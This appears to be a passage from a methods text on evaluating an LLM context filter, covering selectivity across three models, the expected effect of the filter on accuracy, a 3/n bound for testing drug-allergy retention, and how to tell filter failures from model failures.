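| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 56 | 74% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11 | 16 | 18% |

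GPT-4.1-mini has higher selectivity than Llama (0.39 against 0.20), but it would usually remove something a three-part answer needs. Llama would rarely do this, but it would remove so little that it might not be worth running.

The filter's errors are unlikely to be independent. If it tends to keep or drop all three passages together, all three could survive up to 90% of the time. The chance could also be lower than 73%, because facts that are relevant only in combination can look irrelevant on their own.

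Whether a filter is worth using depends on how much each error costs. If s is the chance that everything needed survives, then

accuracy with the filter = s × (accuracy when nothing is missing) + (1 − s) × (accuracy when something is missing)

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without a filter. With the filter, it answers 80% correctly when no relevant passage is missing and 20% when one is. If the filter keeps every relevant passage for 73% of questions (s = 0.73), overall accuracy rises only slightly, to about 64%. The filter lowers accuracy when s falls below two thirds. If each question needs three passages and the filter drops them independently, it must keep about 87% of relevant passages to stay above that threshold.

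A hospital may need a much stricter standard for facts such as drug allergies. If a filter loses none of n relevant facts in a test, the 95% upper limit on its true loss rate is roughly 3 ÷ n. To show that the filter loses fewer than 2% of allergies, the hospital would therefore need to test it on about 150 records that mention an allergy and find no losses.

The hospital should then rerun its null control and its matched relevant facts with the filter in place. Suppose that, without the filter, the model changed its recommendation for 80% of relevant facts and 30% of irrelevant ones. With the filter, the rates are 50% and 3%. Selectivity has fallen from 0.50 to 0.47, and the model now misses half of the facts that should change its advice. The null control alone would not reveal this, because it would show only the drop from 30% to 3%.

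Every prompt in this test has to go through the filter, including the baseline. A filter that rewrites prompts changes their wording, so comparing a filtered prompt that had a file number with an unfiltered one that did not would mix any remaining effect of the file number with the effect of the rewording. The filter may also make different choices each time it runs, so the noise floor has to come from repeated runs of the filter and the model together.

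Saved copies of the filtered prompts show whether the filter or the model failed. If the penicillin allergy is missing from the filtered prompt, the filter removed it. If the allergy is still there and the recommendation doesn't change, the model is at fault. If the file number is gone from every filtered prompt but the recommendations still differ between odd and even numbers, the number probably influenced what else the filter kept.
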